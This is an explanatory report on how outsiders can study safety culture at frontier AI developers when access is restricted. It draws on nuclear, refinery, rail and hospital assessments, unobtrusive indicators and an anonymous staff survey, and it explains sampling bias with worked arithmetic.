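# Studying safety culture inside AI developers when access is restricted

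## What is safety culture, and what stops outsiders from observing it at AI developers?

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that shape how an organisation handles risk. Researchers have studied it in nuclear plants, railways, hospitals and oil rigs, often after an accident and with a regulator or public inquiry providing access. There is now reason to study it at AI developers too, which here means the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, mostly decide for themselves whether a bad result should delay a release, and control which outsiders can observe that work.

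### Where the term comes from

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of its electrical systems. Four months later Soviet scientists presented their account of the accident at an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meeting in Vienna. The agency's expert advisers, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), then wrote the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which concluded that a plant needs a "nuclear safety culture" as well as properly reviewed procedures. INSAG did not explain the phrase in any detail, and people in the industry began to use it in whatever sense suited them.

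In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), INSAG defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make nuclear safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". A 2016 IAEA standard keeps the wording but extends it from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces the 2016 version in a glossary of radiation protection.

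INSAG's definition describes a good safety culture, so a plant either has one or lacks it, and INSAG does write of Chernobyl's "lack of safety culture". A neutral definition like the one at the head of this section is more useful for research on AI developers because it can describe a safety culture that is bad, patchy or just unusual. INSAG's wording also requires someone to judge how much attention an issue warrants, and people who work on AI disagree widely about how dangerous the models are. One engineer could call a two-day test diligent and another call the same test reckless, depending on what they think the model can do.

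Other industries have not agreed on a definition of safety culture either. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, guidance from the British rail safety body, lists competing definitions, from "a safety ethic" to "the way we do things around here", and acknowledges that there is no universal one.

INSAG also expected that anyone in the nuclear business who read its description of safety culture would reply that they already did all this. It recommended that assessors test for the underlying attitudes, which can't be observed directly, by looking at the visible signs they produce. Outsiders who study AI developers use the same method but can see far fewer signs.

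### Three layers of culture

The usual account of organisational culture comes from Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (Schein, 2010) divides culture into three levels by how visible each is to an observer.

Artefacts are whatever a visitor can see, hear or read, such as the building, jargon, organisation chart, rituals and formal documents. An AI developer's safety framework is the obvious example. This is its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Espoused values are what members say they stand for, as when a chief executive tells a conference that safety comes first. Basic assumptions are beliefs so familiar that members no longer notice them and find alternatives hard to imagine.

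An observer who wanted to see the basic assumptions at an AI developer would need to be in the room when a test result threatens a launch date. If a test suggests, days before release, that a model can give real help to someone planning an attack, the managers might move the date, repeat the test under gentler conditions, or decide that the threshold was always meant to be higher. The observer could learn from what they do and from whether anyone present thinks there is a choice to make. An organisation can easily hold both an espoused value and a basic assumption that conflicts with it. The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002), which applies Schein's scheme to nuclear plants, gives "Safety is the top priority" as an example of an espoused value and "Risks have to be taken to achieve targets" as an example of a basic assumption.

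Schein argues that a group's assumptions grow out of success. A leader proposes a solution, it works repeatedly, and the group eventually forgets that it was a guess. By that logic, a company that has released ten models after short tests without a disaster may come to take it for granted that tests are short.

Schein warns mainly about the top layer, artefacts, which he calls easy to observe and very difficult to decipher. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but for different purposes that an observer could not infer from the shape alone. Observers who infer assumptions directly from artefacts tend to project their own background onto them. A former nuclear inspector might see an AI company's informal chat channels as a sign of carelessness, while a software engineer would see a quick way to report faults. Espoused values can also mislead. Schein notes that Hewlett-Packard was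 famous for preaching teamwork, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

Schein (2014) later doubted, in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, that a whole organisation has one set of assumptions about safety. He points out that cultures belong to groups, and that an organisation contains at least three groups with different ideas of safety: executives, who mostly watch the finances; engineers, who want to design human error out of the system; and operators, who cope with the surprises. If he is right, a finding about the researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities may not apply to the people who set its release date, and a phrase like "OpenAI's safety culture" may refer to several different cultures.

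### What safety culture is not

Safety climate is what staff say about safety at one moment, usually in answer to a questionnaire. The IAEA describes climate as more conscious and shorter-lived than culture, and Schein treats it as one of the artefacts that culture produces. A staff survey in the week after a respected safety lead resigns would pick up a change in climate, but the mood might recover within a month, and the underlying assumptions might never have changed. Most measurement tools capture climate or something close to it. They ask about things like leadership, communication and blame, three of the five indicators in HSE's *A review of the safety culture and safety climate literature*, a study for British rail inspectors.

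Written policy is also distinct from safety culture. INSAG's reassessment of Chernobyl, *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), found that Soviet regulations had contained many of the requirements of a safety culture, but nobody had enforced them.

This distinction matters when interpreting the documents AI developers publish, which are the most convenient evidence about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies, and 8 received 10% or less on risk culture. Google DeepMind's framework also scored 10% on leadership's commitment to managing risk, but the company presents it as a complement to Google's existing safety practices. The score does not capture those practices, whatever they are. Because the scores rate only the documents, a company can score low despite careful habits that nobody wrote down, or high for rules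 that nobody follows.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past technological disasters, takes up the scholar Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. In the view behind this warning, culture makes actions legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one. A policy may give every employee the right to object to a launch, but whether an employee could use that right and still have a career at the company depends on its culture.

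### The gates

A gatekeeper is a person or office that decides whether a researcher may reach staff, sites, systems or records. An AI developer has several.

Security is the most obvious barrier to outside observers. Offices require a badge, and the chat messages, test logs and launch decisions that would reveal most about culture are on internal systems. Much of this is reasonable, since a thief who copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would have the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic credit on risk culture for a commitment to regular compulsory training in information security, although such training, while sensible, also teaches staff to keep outsiders out.

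Confidentiality contracts also restrict what employees can tell outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports the company's explanation that they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information. The three accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, and the company defended its decision. An outsider cannot tell from this which account is true, but either way, their colleagues have a new reason to hesitate before answering an outside researcher's questions.

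Staff who could lose their equity also have a financial reason not to talk to outsiders, since equity is often a large part of their pay at these companies. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit contracts made the threat of losing equity explicit by tying what staff had already earned to a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company.

Developers also control what outsiders see. A communications office picks which employee will speak to a visitor and may sit in on the conversation. Managers can review staff research before publication and delay or withhold it, and outsiders cannot count the papers that were held back. The developer also chooses which version of a model outsiders may test, for how long, with which safeguards switched on, and on what terms they may publish, which limits their ability to check safety claims directly. Most researchers have far less access than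 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes for auditors, who would see companies' internal safety analyses as well as raw test results and judge whether the culture encourages staff to look for hidden faults before they cause an incident.

### Why the gate is a research problem

Access restrictions reduce the amount of evidence that reaches outsiders. They also change what kind of evidence reaches them, and the developer being studied influences that change.

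The Chernobyl inquiry that gave safety culture its name relied mainly on information from the Soviet delegation. More than 500 experts from 62 countries met in Vienna in 1986, but their number made little difference because they all heard the same account. The Soviet presentation, which INSAG praised as "frank and open", put almost all the blame on the plant's operators. By 1992 the IAEA had to withdraw some of that blame. The operators had not broken a rule against running the reactor continuously at low power, because no such rule existed at the time. The Soviet account had also left out a fault in the emergency shutdown rods, discovered at another plant in 1983, which could raise the reactor's power as the rods went in. INSAG wrote that its first report would certainly have been different had it known about the rods. It stood by the charge of poor safety culture, but extended it from the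 plant to the Soviet designers and regulators.

Selection bias occurs when the people or documents a researcher sees differ systematically from those the researcher doesn't see. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 staff believe it rushes its safety tests. One researcher finds interviewees through the press office, which is four times as likely to put forward a contented employee as a worried one, so about 10% of them voice the worry. Another researcher appeals for staff willing to talk in private, and worried employees are five times as likely to reply, so the figure is about 68%. Both figures are far from the true share of 30%, even though everyone interviewed told the truth.

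If a share *p* of staff are worried, and a worried person is *r* times as likely as a contented one to end up in the sample, the expected share of worried people in the sample is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*). A larger sample does not correct this bias, because *r* stays the same. The gatekeeper can influence *r*, and the researcher usually cannot observe it.

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or when another person applies it. It has construct validity if it captures what it is named after. A count of employees with "safety" in their job titles could be very reliable, since any two people would reach the same total, but it would have poor construct validity if half of those employees moderate content or write press material. Poor construct validity is a common weakness in research from outside. *Unobtrusive Indicators of Culture for Organizations* (Reader,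 Gillespie and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 35 articles that measured corporate culture from existing data, without engaging employees, and judged 48% of their 135 indicators to have good or promising construct validity. Those indicators concerned culture in general, and safety culture at a secretive company is probably harder to measure.

Triangulation means checking one claim against several kinds of evidence whose errors have different causes. Reader and colleagues note that managers write annual reports to impress investors, while disgruntled employees may write a disproportionate share of online reviews. If both sources support the same conclusion, neither bias can easily explain the agreement. Triangulation works only if the causes of error differ. Three news stories based on one former employee's account are a single piece of evidence, and fear of losing equity could make interviews,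 online reviews and leaks all scarcer.

### What outsiders can still use

Schein thought that researchers who want to uncover a culture's assumptions quickly have to talk to insiders, preferably in groups, and that questionnaires capture only selected elements of a culture. Self-reports also have weaknesses, so *Developing a battery of measures for unobtrusive indicators of organisational culture* treats data gathered without employees' involvement as a supplement to surveys. The table lists the main kinds of evidence about AI developers and how deep a level of culture each can reveal. A system card, in the second-to-last row, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.

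| Evidence | Layers within reach |
|---|---|
| Interviews with current or former staff | Espoused values; assumptions, if the interviewer can ask why people break a rule |
| Staff surveys | Climate and espoused values |
| Fieldwork at the edges, such as conferences and social events | Artefacts such as jargon and stories; some assumptions, given time |
| Whistleblower accounts, leaked documents and court records | Potentially all three, for the episodes they happen to cover |
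| Job postings and staff counts | Artefacts |
| System cards and safety frameworks | Artefacts, and the espoused values written into them |
| Access that the company grants or the law compels | Potentially all three, within the agreed or legal scope |

The boundaries between artefacts, espoused values and underlying beliefs are looser than a table suggests. An employee's online review is an artefact, but Reader and colleagues observe that such reviews can describe concrete incidents that expose underlying beliefs. They also note that gaps between what an organisation espouses and what it does are especially revealing of its priorities. An outsider can therefore learn more from some pairs of documents than from either document alone, such as a framework that promises to delay a release if a test goes badly and a record of what managers did when a test went badly.

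## How do other industries measure safety culture, with and without access?

Nuclear inspectors can enter a plant, read its fault logs and question its staff, so their methods give a standard for judging what outsiders can learn about AI developers. Researchers have also tried to measure companies' culture from outside, using annual reports, online employee reviews and data on executives. They have had some success in predicting misconduct, but they have mostly studied aspects of culture other than safety.

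### A full assessment, step by step

The IAEA sends teams to assess the safety culture of nuclear organisations. According to its *ISCA review mission*, the teams use document review, questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation.

Assessors would naturally start with documents, which help them decide what to ask about later. Guidance for inspectors at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, highlights the corrective action programme, which a plant uses to identify, rank and fix faults. An inspector who finds that managers closed a report of a serious fault without having it repaired learns something about their priorities that the plant's safety policy would not show.

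A questionnaire can reach the whole workforce and lets assessors compare departments or ranks, but it covers only what its designers thought to ask. In interviews, assessors can follow up odd results, such as a department where everyone praises the reporting system but nobody uses it. In focus groups, colleagues may correct one another's accounts, and an assessor can notice which subjects the participants go quiet on. Assessors can also observe meetings and ordinary work to check whether people behave as they said they did.

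The team combines all this into what the IAEA calls an "image" of the culture, then compares it with the agency's safety standards and list of safety culture characteristics. This order is useful because a reader who disagrees with the standards can still use the description.

Most industries combine several methods in this way, but hospitals usually rely on surveys alone. *Dimensions of safety culture* (Churruca, Ellis et al., 2021) reviewed 694 studies of safety culture in hospitals and found that 95.5% used only surveys. The studies used 88 different surveys, none of which appeared to cover all 11 themes the review identified. The 31 studies that used interviews or other qualitative methods were more likely to identify factors outside those themes, including improvisation and the pressures of the situation, both of which would matter at an AI developer in the week before a launch.

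### The Baker Panel's study of BP

On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. That August, the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent study of its safety culture. BP agreed and paid for the study, which produced the report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). The panel is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, the Chemical Safety Board's chairman called the report an "unprecedented insight" into the safety culture of one of the world's largest corporations.

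The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people across five refineries and BP's corporate offices. About 360 were hourly workers and contractors, who typically spoke for 60 to 90 minutes with no lawyer, manager or union official in the room. The staff assured them that BP would not learn what they had said. A BP lawyer did attend the interviews with senior refinery managers and corporate executives. The panel thought both groups were generally candid, but it had no way to test this.

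The panel found no suitable survey about process safety, which concerns explosions, leaks and other major accidents, so it wrote its own questionnaire, with 65 items such as "workers don't bother to report minor process-related incidents, accidents, or near misses". Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 (72%) replied. The panel treated an item as broadly healthy if more than 80% of answers were favourable, and thought that managers should pay particular attention if more than 25% were unfavourable. It admitted that these cut-offs were judgements, and argued that a workforce survey about catastrophic accidents needs stricter ones than a survey about whether employees like their managers.

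Technical consultants also spent two weeks at each of four refineries. (At Texas City the panel relied mainly on another auditor's work.) At Whiting, in Indiana, they found pressure building up between several safety valves and the rupture disks that protect them. Operators had recorded the same fault in seven of the eight devices in every quarterly log for the previous two years, but it had remained. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger space shuttle disaster, called such gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalisation of deviance. A questionnaire might well have missed the problem, since people who had stopped noticing the fault would have had no reason to mention it.

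The panel found material deficiencies in process safety at all five refineries, but the refineries did not share one culture. Cherry Point, in Washington state, had a "very positive, open, and trusting environment", while Texas City, Toledo and Whiting had failed to establish one. Headquarters could not see these differences clearly because BP combined the refineries' figures as it passed them upward. BP also used injury rates as its main measure of process safety. The rates improved as workers had fewer falls and vehicle accidents, and the company was reassured about the risk of explosions. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if its managers took a drop in offensive answers as evidence that a model would not help someone build a weapon.

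BP's leaders were themselves mistaken about the state of their refineries, so even an honest interview with the chief executive could have misled a researcher. This is a reason to prefer evidence from several levels of a company, at AI developers as much as at oil companies.

Even this study had gaps. The panel received more than 340,000 pages of documents, but it could not compel BP to produce anything. BP withheld legally privileged documents, most personnel records, certain emails and a few papers it considered sensitive. The panel could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money. It also had no earlier survey of BP to compare with its own, and without equivalent data from other companies, it could not say whether BP was better or worse than its competitors.

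### Shorter checklists and missing answers

After public inquiries into the train crashes at Southall and Ladbroke Grove, Britain's rail inspectorate asked for a practical inspection toolkit built on a few indicators known to influence safety culture. The Health and Safety Executive lists five: leadership, two-way communication, employee involvement, learning culture and attitude towards blame. An inspector can look for concrete evidence of each, for example by asking what happened to the last driver who reported their own mistake. The list is short enough to use on an ordinary visit, but the inspector still needs access.

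Many people also do not answer questionnaires. Ellis, Pomare and colleagues (2022), in *Predictors of response rates of safety culture questionnaires in healthcare*, collected 893 hospital studies and found response rates from 4.2% to 100%, with a mean of 66.5%. Electronic and postal questionnaires tended to get lower response rates than those handed out in person. The mean is above the 60% that, by a common rule of thumb, a survey must exceed to capture culture rather than opinion. The true average may be lower, however, because about a quarter of the studies did not report a response rate and unpublished surveys may have done worse. *Demographic differences between health care workers who did or did not respond* states that surveys rarely reach 60%, and cites a study in which only 33% of physicians replied.

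How much a low response rate distorts a survey depends on who doesn't reply. If a fraction *r* of staff reply and a fraction *q* of those who reply are worried, the true share of worried staff is between *rq*, if nobody else is worried, and *rq* + (1 − *r*), if everybody else is. If 20% of respondents were worried, the Baker Panel's response rate of 72% would put the true share between about 14% and 42%. *From Safety Culture Assessment to Organisational Priorities*, a study of several surgical departments, had a response rate of 25.1%, which would widen the range to between about 5% and 80%.

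These are worst cases, and people who don't respond are usually busy rather than critical. But the surgical study suggests that fear of criticising the organisation may have deterred some people from replying, despite its promise of anonymity. By the same arithmetic, a survey that just meets the 60% rule of thumb leaves a range of 40 percentage points, so the rule offers limited protection if the people with the most to say are the least likely to reply.

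### Measuring culture without asking anyone

Unobtrusive indicators measure culture from existing data. The idea goes back to a 1966 book by the psychologist Eugene Webb and colleagues, who wanted to measure people's behaviour without changing it. Online reviews that workers posted years before a study, for example, can't have been influenced by it, whereas workers filling in a safety questionnaire know what their employer would like to hear.

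Reader and colleagues reviewed 135 indicators, which came from 16 kinds of data. Most are based on either text or company practices. Researchers treat the words that managers or employees choose as a sign of what they value, and practices, such as how a company pays its executives, as a sign of managers' priorities.

Annual reports are the most common source. Researchers counted references to competition and to concern for employees in the reports of 59 merging companies, and found that these were associated with how well the companies performed after the merger. Employee reviews allow much larger studies. One researcher analysed 1.8 million of them and found that language about results was associated with a short-term rise in a company's value and a long-term fall. Executive data include the quality of a company's internal financial controls, which researchers have used as a sign of how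 much senior managers care about integrity.

Reader and colleagues judged that only 81 of the 135 indicators measured shared values. For instance, they rejected executives' political affiliations because these may have nothing to do with the company's culture, and lawsuits because these may reflect the values of the people suing. Only 12 indicators had good construct validity, meaning evidence both that the measurement worked properly and that it was related to some outcome. Another 52 had only one of these kinds of evidence. About 82% of the indicators drawn from employee reviews, annual reports and emails had good or promising validity, a higher share than for indicators based on practices.

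But word counts can mislead. An employee who writes about ethics may be praising the company or reporting a fraud, and a manager who writes about innovation may be worried that there isn't any. Researchers can reduce the confusion by separating the "pros" and "cons" sections of a review, or by measuring whether the surrounding words are positive. Reader and colleagues sorted the indicators by two standard models of culture, which include categories such as integrity, teamwork and customer focus but no separate category for safety. Anyone who wants to use these methods on an AI developer would therefore have to build and test a safety measure first.

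Tom Reader and Alex Gillespie tested whether many indicators would work better together. *Developing a battery of measures for unobtrusive indicators of organisational culture* describes 83 indicators from seven sources, including earnings calls, employee reviews and executive data, which they designed to measure eight dimensions of culture at 312 large European companies. Indicators of the same dimension, such as integrity, should have moved together whether they came from employee reviews or earnings calls. Instead the indicators clustered by source, and Reader and Gillespie could not establish a coherent set of reliable dimensions.

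They think the sources differ because employees write the reviews and managers speak on the calls. That fits the Baker Panel's finding that people at BP's headquarters and people at its refineries had different ideas of how safe the refineries were. Alternatively, each source may have its own bias that affects every indicator drawn from it. Either way, a researcher should not average the sources into a single score for a company's culture. Reporting employees' and managers' views separately, and asking why they differ, would be more informative.

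### Do the indicators predict trouble?

The battery distinguished between companies and between industries, but only one of its eight dimensions, customer focus, was associated with the measure of profitability that Reader and Gillespie tested as an outcome. Research on misconduct has a better predictive record.

*Tone at the Bottom* (Campbell and Shang, 2021) looked for signs of corporate misconduct in reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers anonymously. Campbell and Shang reasoned that knowledge of misconduct, and of the habits that allow it, is probably widespread among staff and shows up in what they write. The blog post *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct* describes their data, which covered more than 4,000 public companies between 2008 and 2016 and a vocabulary of more than 11,500 words. They used an algorithm to identify which words tended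 to come before violations recorded in a database run by Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate misconduct.

The resulting measure separated high-risk from low-risk companies and improved predictions on data not used to build it. It could give at least a year's warning. It also picked up signs of trouble at Wells Fargo between 2009 and 2013, before the news broke in 2016 that the bank had opened two million fake accounts.

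This is impressive for a source that costs the researcher almost nothing, but the words are a reason to be cautious about applying the measure to AI developers. According to Good Jobs First, they include "favoritism", "harass" and "hostile", which would be bad signs almost anywhere, but also "bureaucracy", "compliance" and "strict". An engineer who complains about strict procedures and bureaucracy at an AI developer may be describing a company that checks its models properly before release, and a measure trained on thousands of ordinary companies could give that company a worse score for those checks.

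Simple star ratings also carry some information. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* (2017) used employees' ratings to link weak culture to unreliable financial reporting. The same blog's *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* reports that overall ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations during years of misconduct, which is a small change. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating from a misconduct year would be lower than one from a normal year about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

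The fall was concentrated among older employees, those in the company's headquarters state and those more likely to be managers, which suggests that other staff did not know. At an AI developer, only a few dozen people might know about a worrying test result, and their reviews, if they dared to write any, would barely change the company's average.

An indicator can also predict better than chance and still be wrong about most of the companies it flags. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 companies will have a serious failure, and an indicator flags 80% of those 50 and 20% of the rest. It would flag 230 companies, of which only 40, or about 17%, would fail. A regulator could use that list to decide where to send inspectors, but being on it wouldn't justify announcing that a particular company had a bad culture.

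Fleming and Cairns make a related objection in *Safety Culture Indicators*, a study for the railway industry. They collected 154 existing indicators and asked experts to rate whether each was related to safety culture, practical to collect and clear about what counted as good or bad. Only 27 passed, and many of the others had apparently come into use with little or no evaluation. Fleming and Cairns think even the 27 that passed offer limited insight and can't replace a proper assessment, though they may help a company find things to improve.

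The objection is stronger for outsiders than for companies. A railway manager who sees an odd figure can ask a colleague about it and learn within an afternoon if it is misleading. An outsider often has nobody to ask and may publish the figure as a finding. When outsiders study AI developers, indicators are therefore best used to choose what to investigate next, and a bad score on its own should count for little.

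### What carries over to AI developers

There are too few AI developers to use most of the statistical methods in this research. In a sample of 312 companies, a correlation of about 0.11 between an indicator and an outcome is enough to be statistically significant by the usual test. With 15 companies it would have to reach 0.51, and with 5 companies 0.88, which is much stronger than social scientists normally expect. Researchers could use an indicator that others have tested on thousands of ordinary companies, but they would have to assume that it means the same thing at an AI developer.

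AI developers are also young, so investigators have less history to examine. Anthropic dates only from 2021 and xAI from 2023. In the ten years before the explosion at Texas City, the same part of the plant had four serious incidents in which it released flammable vapour that did not ignite, and an investigator could ask what managers had learned from them. A clean record over a few years would not be very reassuring, since the Baker Panel warned that time without an accident can lead to complacency.

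Evidence about safety culture goes out of date quickly when a company is growing fast. If a company doubles its staff every year, half of the people eligible for this year's survey were not there for the last one, and a review from two years ago describes a company a quarter of the size. Small teams are hard to study even with full access. To protect anonymity, the Baker Panel published no results for groups of fewer than 15 people, so it largely left three occupations out of its separate comparisons. An AI developer's team for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities could easily have fewer than 15 people.

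Checking what people say against records of what they did, as the consultants did with the logs at Whiting, is the practice that carries over best. The nuclear assessors' method of comparing a culture with an agreed standard is harder to copy, because AI developers have only the beginnings of such a standard. The most official one is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. One of its measures commits companies to promoting a "healthy risk culture" and gives seven example signs of one. The table lists each sign beside what an outsider could hope to see.

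| Sign of a healthy risk culture in the EU code | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | Public statements, but rarely what leaders tell staff |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Little, unless someone leaves or leaks |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments | Scraps of evidence on pay and reporting lines |
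| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Nothing, unless the company publishes the results |
| Staff use internal reporting channels and the company acts on reports | Nothing, unless the company publishes figures |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | The policy, if it is public |
| The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about serious risks | Disputes that reach the press or a court |

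The code's signs cover leadership, communication and blame from the British rail list. The requirement to act on reports partly covers learning, but nothing obvious covers employee involvement. By Fleming and Cairns's standards, the signs are clearly related to safety culture, and many would be practical for a company to collect, but they are much less clear about what counts as a pass. The code does not specify how many staff must feel comfortable raising concerns, or how a company would show that it had acted "appropriately" on a report. It also offers the signs only as examples, so a company can follow the code without running the survey.

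The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and it can ask for documents that the public will not see. Another measure in the code requires managers to oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Baker Panel asked BP for similar figures, but the company did not generally keep separate headcounts or budgets for process safety. An AI developer may not keep them either, so outsiders who try to count its safety staff might have no official total to check against.

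## What can interviews and staff surveys show?

The most direct way to learn how staff at an AI developer think about risk is to ask them. Drawing a random sample requires a full list of employees, which only the company has. Outside researchers have to rely on whoever they can find who is willing to talk, and this causes many of the problems with their results.

### Finding people who will talk

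Interviewers often begin with people they know and ask each to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. It suits a secretive industry because people are more likely to trust a stranger if a colleague introduces them. But people tend to recommend colleagues they agree with. If thirty interviewees were all recruited through two members of one safety team, they may reveal little about the rest of the company, so researchers should report how many separate starting points they had as well as how many people they interviewed.

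Former staff are easier to find, since many list their old jobs online, and they no longer risk dismissal. But they may still own equity or be bound by a contract that limits what they can say, and their knowledge goes out of date. People who left over safety probably also have more to say about it than people who left for a higher salary. An open call can reach people outside the researcher's circle, but it mostly attracts those with a strong reason to reply.

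McLean (2024) acknowledges these compromises in *Big Picture AI Safety*, which draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean chose them for their variety of opinion and background, their seniority, and partly because they were easy to find. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older and influential AI safety organisation, was available, although many interviewees criticised it. Similarly, if safety researchers at an AI developer agree to interviews and product managers don't, the interviewer could hear about the product team only from people who argue with it.

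McLean also warns readers not to treat counts of opinions as votes. Seven of the 17 interviewees thought that the first human-level AI would be much like the language models of the time, and four leaned towards something quite different. The other six did not necessarily disagree with the seven, because not every subject came up in every interview. Likewise, if 5 of 20 insiders mention pressure to cut tests short, at least five thought it worth raising, but the interviewer may never have asked the other 15 about it.

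### Checking who is speaking and whether they are right

An interviewer can confirm that someone works at a company by looking at a staff badge on a video call or asking a mutual contact. An email from a work account would be better proof, but it would leave a record with the employer.

Confirming what an interviewee says takes time. Suppose an engineer claims that managers cut a safety test from two weeks to three days. The interviewer should ask which model it was, who made the decision, and whether the engineer was in the meeting or heard about it afterwards. A second witness helps only if they know about the test from their own work. A dated test log would be better than either witness. The interviewer can also put the claim to the company, which might show that the test was shorter because a new tool ran it faster.

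Some of the frankest interviews are the hardest for others to check. Qureshi describes a writer's long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at leading AI companies. Almost none of them knew what career advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old, and they admitted that mass job losses were coming. People might not say that with a press officer present, but readers cannot find out who said it and have to trust the writer's judgement of what was typical.

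### A survey of staff at six developers

In 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) launched a survey for employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It goes to individual staff, whereas some other surveys ask companies to describe themselves. It asks what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they can use. The core survey takes about five minutes and an extended part another ten, and staff can also book an interview.

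AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved its structure and questions. Such approval suggests that the study treats participants properly, but it doesn't mean that the people who reply will be typical of the workforce.

The survey is anonymous. AIWI says it does not record internet addresses or use cookies, and stores any contact details separately from the answers. It recommends that staff use a personal device and a private network. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works.

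Anonymity makes it harder to establish that respondents are real employees, and AIWI describes four checks:

- The route by which someone reached the survey gives a first indication of who they are and where they work.
- AIWI looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey.
- Some questions ask for trivial details that only someone inside these organisations should know.
- After the survey closes, AIWI removes answers that contradict one another in ways that suggest bad faith.

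The trivia questions are probably the most useful check, but a former employee might pass them and a new recruit might fail. The last check requires judgement, so AIWI should ideally set its rules before it sees the answers. Without cookies or IP addresses, AIWI could also struggle to notice one person replying several times, which would matter a lot if only a few dozen people take part.

The checks are also in some tension with the promise of anonymity. On its survey page, AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but later says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements are compatible if the promise covers only data that could identify someone. But nervous employees, whose answers the survey most needs, might not read the promise that narrowly.

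Chatbots are a newer threat to anonymous surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a dispute about how common the problem is. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, found that chatbots could infiltrate online surveys. Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, then ran a study and concluded that this was not yet happening. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers examine its detection tool. Prolific's participants also had a record of reliable answers, which an anonymous survey of AI staff can't require.

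AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026. The Information reports that its founders set it up to research and advocate for whistleblower protections at AI companies, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes how it lobbies companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Evidence that staff are afraid to speak up would help that campaign. This doesn't make the survey wrong, but it is a good reason for AIWI to publish the exact questions, the number of replies and the number it discarded.

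### What a few dozen replies can show

Suppose a developer has 1,000 staff, 200 of whom are worried about how it handles safety, and all 1,000 receive a survey. Worried staff have more reason to take part, so 10% of them reply, compared with 2% of the rest. That gives 20 replies from worried staff and 16 from the other 800. In the survey results, 56% of respondents would be worried, compared with 20% of all staff.

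The usual margin of error would not reveal the problem, because it accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and this sample is not random. For 36 replies, the margin is about 16 percentage points either way. The resulting range of 39% to 72% does not include the true figure.

The worst-case arithmetic used for the Baker Panel's survey gives a more defensible range here too. Because 964 people did not reply, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to about 98%, so the survey shows almost nothing about how widespread the worry is.

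Researchers can narrow the range only by assuming something about who replies. If a share *q* of respondents are worried, and worried staff are *k* times as likely to reply as other staff, the true share is *q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*)). With 56% of respondents worried, a *k* of 5 gives the correct answer of 20%, and a *k* of 2 gives 38%. But *k* could also be below 1, because worried staff may be the most afraid of being identified. If they are half as likely to reply as their colleagues, the true share is 71%. A researcher who doesn't know *k* should report the true share under several values of *k*.

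The same 36 replies could still help a researcher discover what kinds of problem exist, though a survey like AIWI's is less useful for measuring how common they are. If 20 real employees are worried, the company has at least 20 worried employees, however they came to be in the sample. If six of them, working in different teams, separately describe managers rewriting a test report before a launch, the researcher has found something serious. AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies, which is sensible because *k* could easily differ between them.

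### Where the 82% figure comes from

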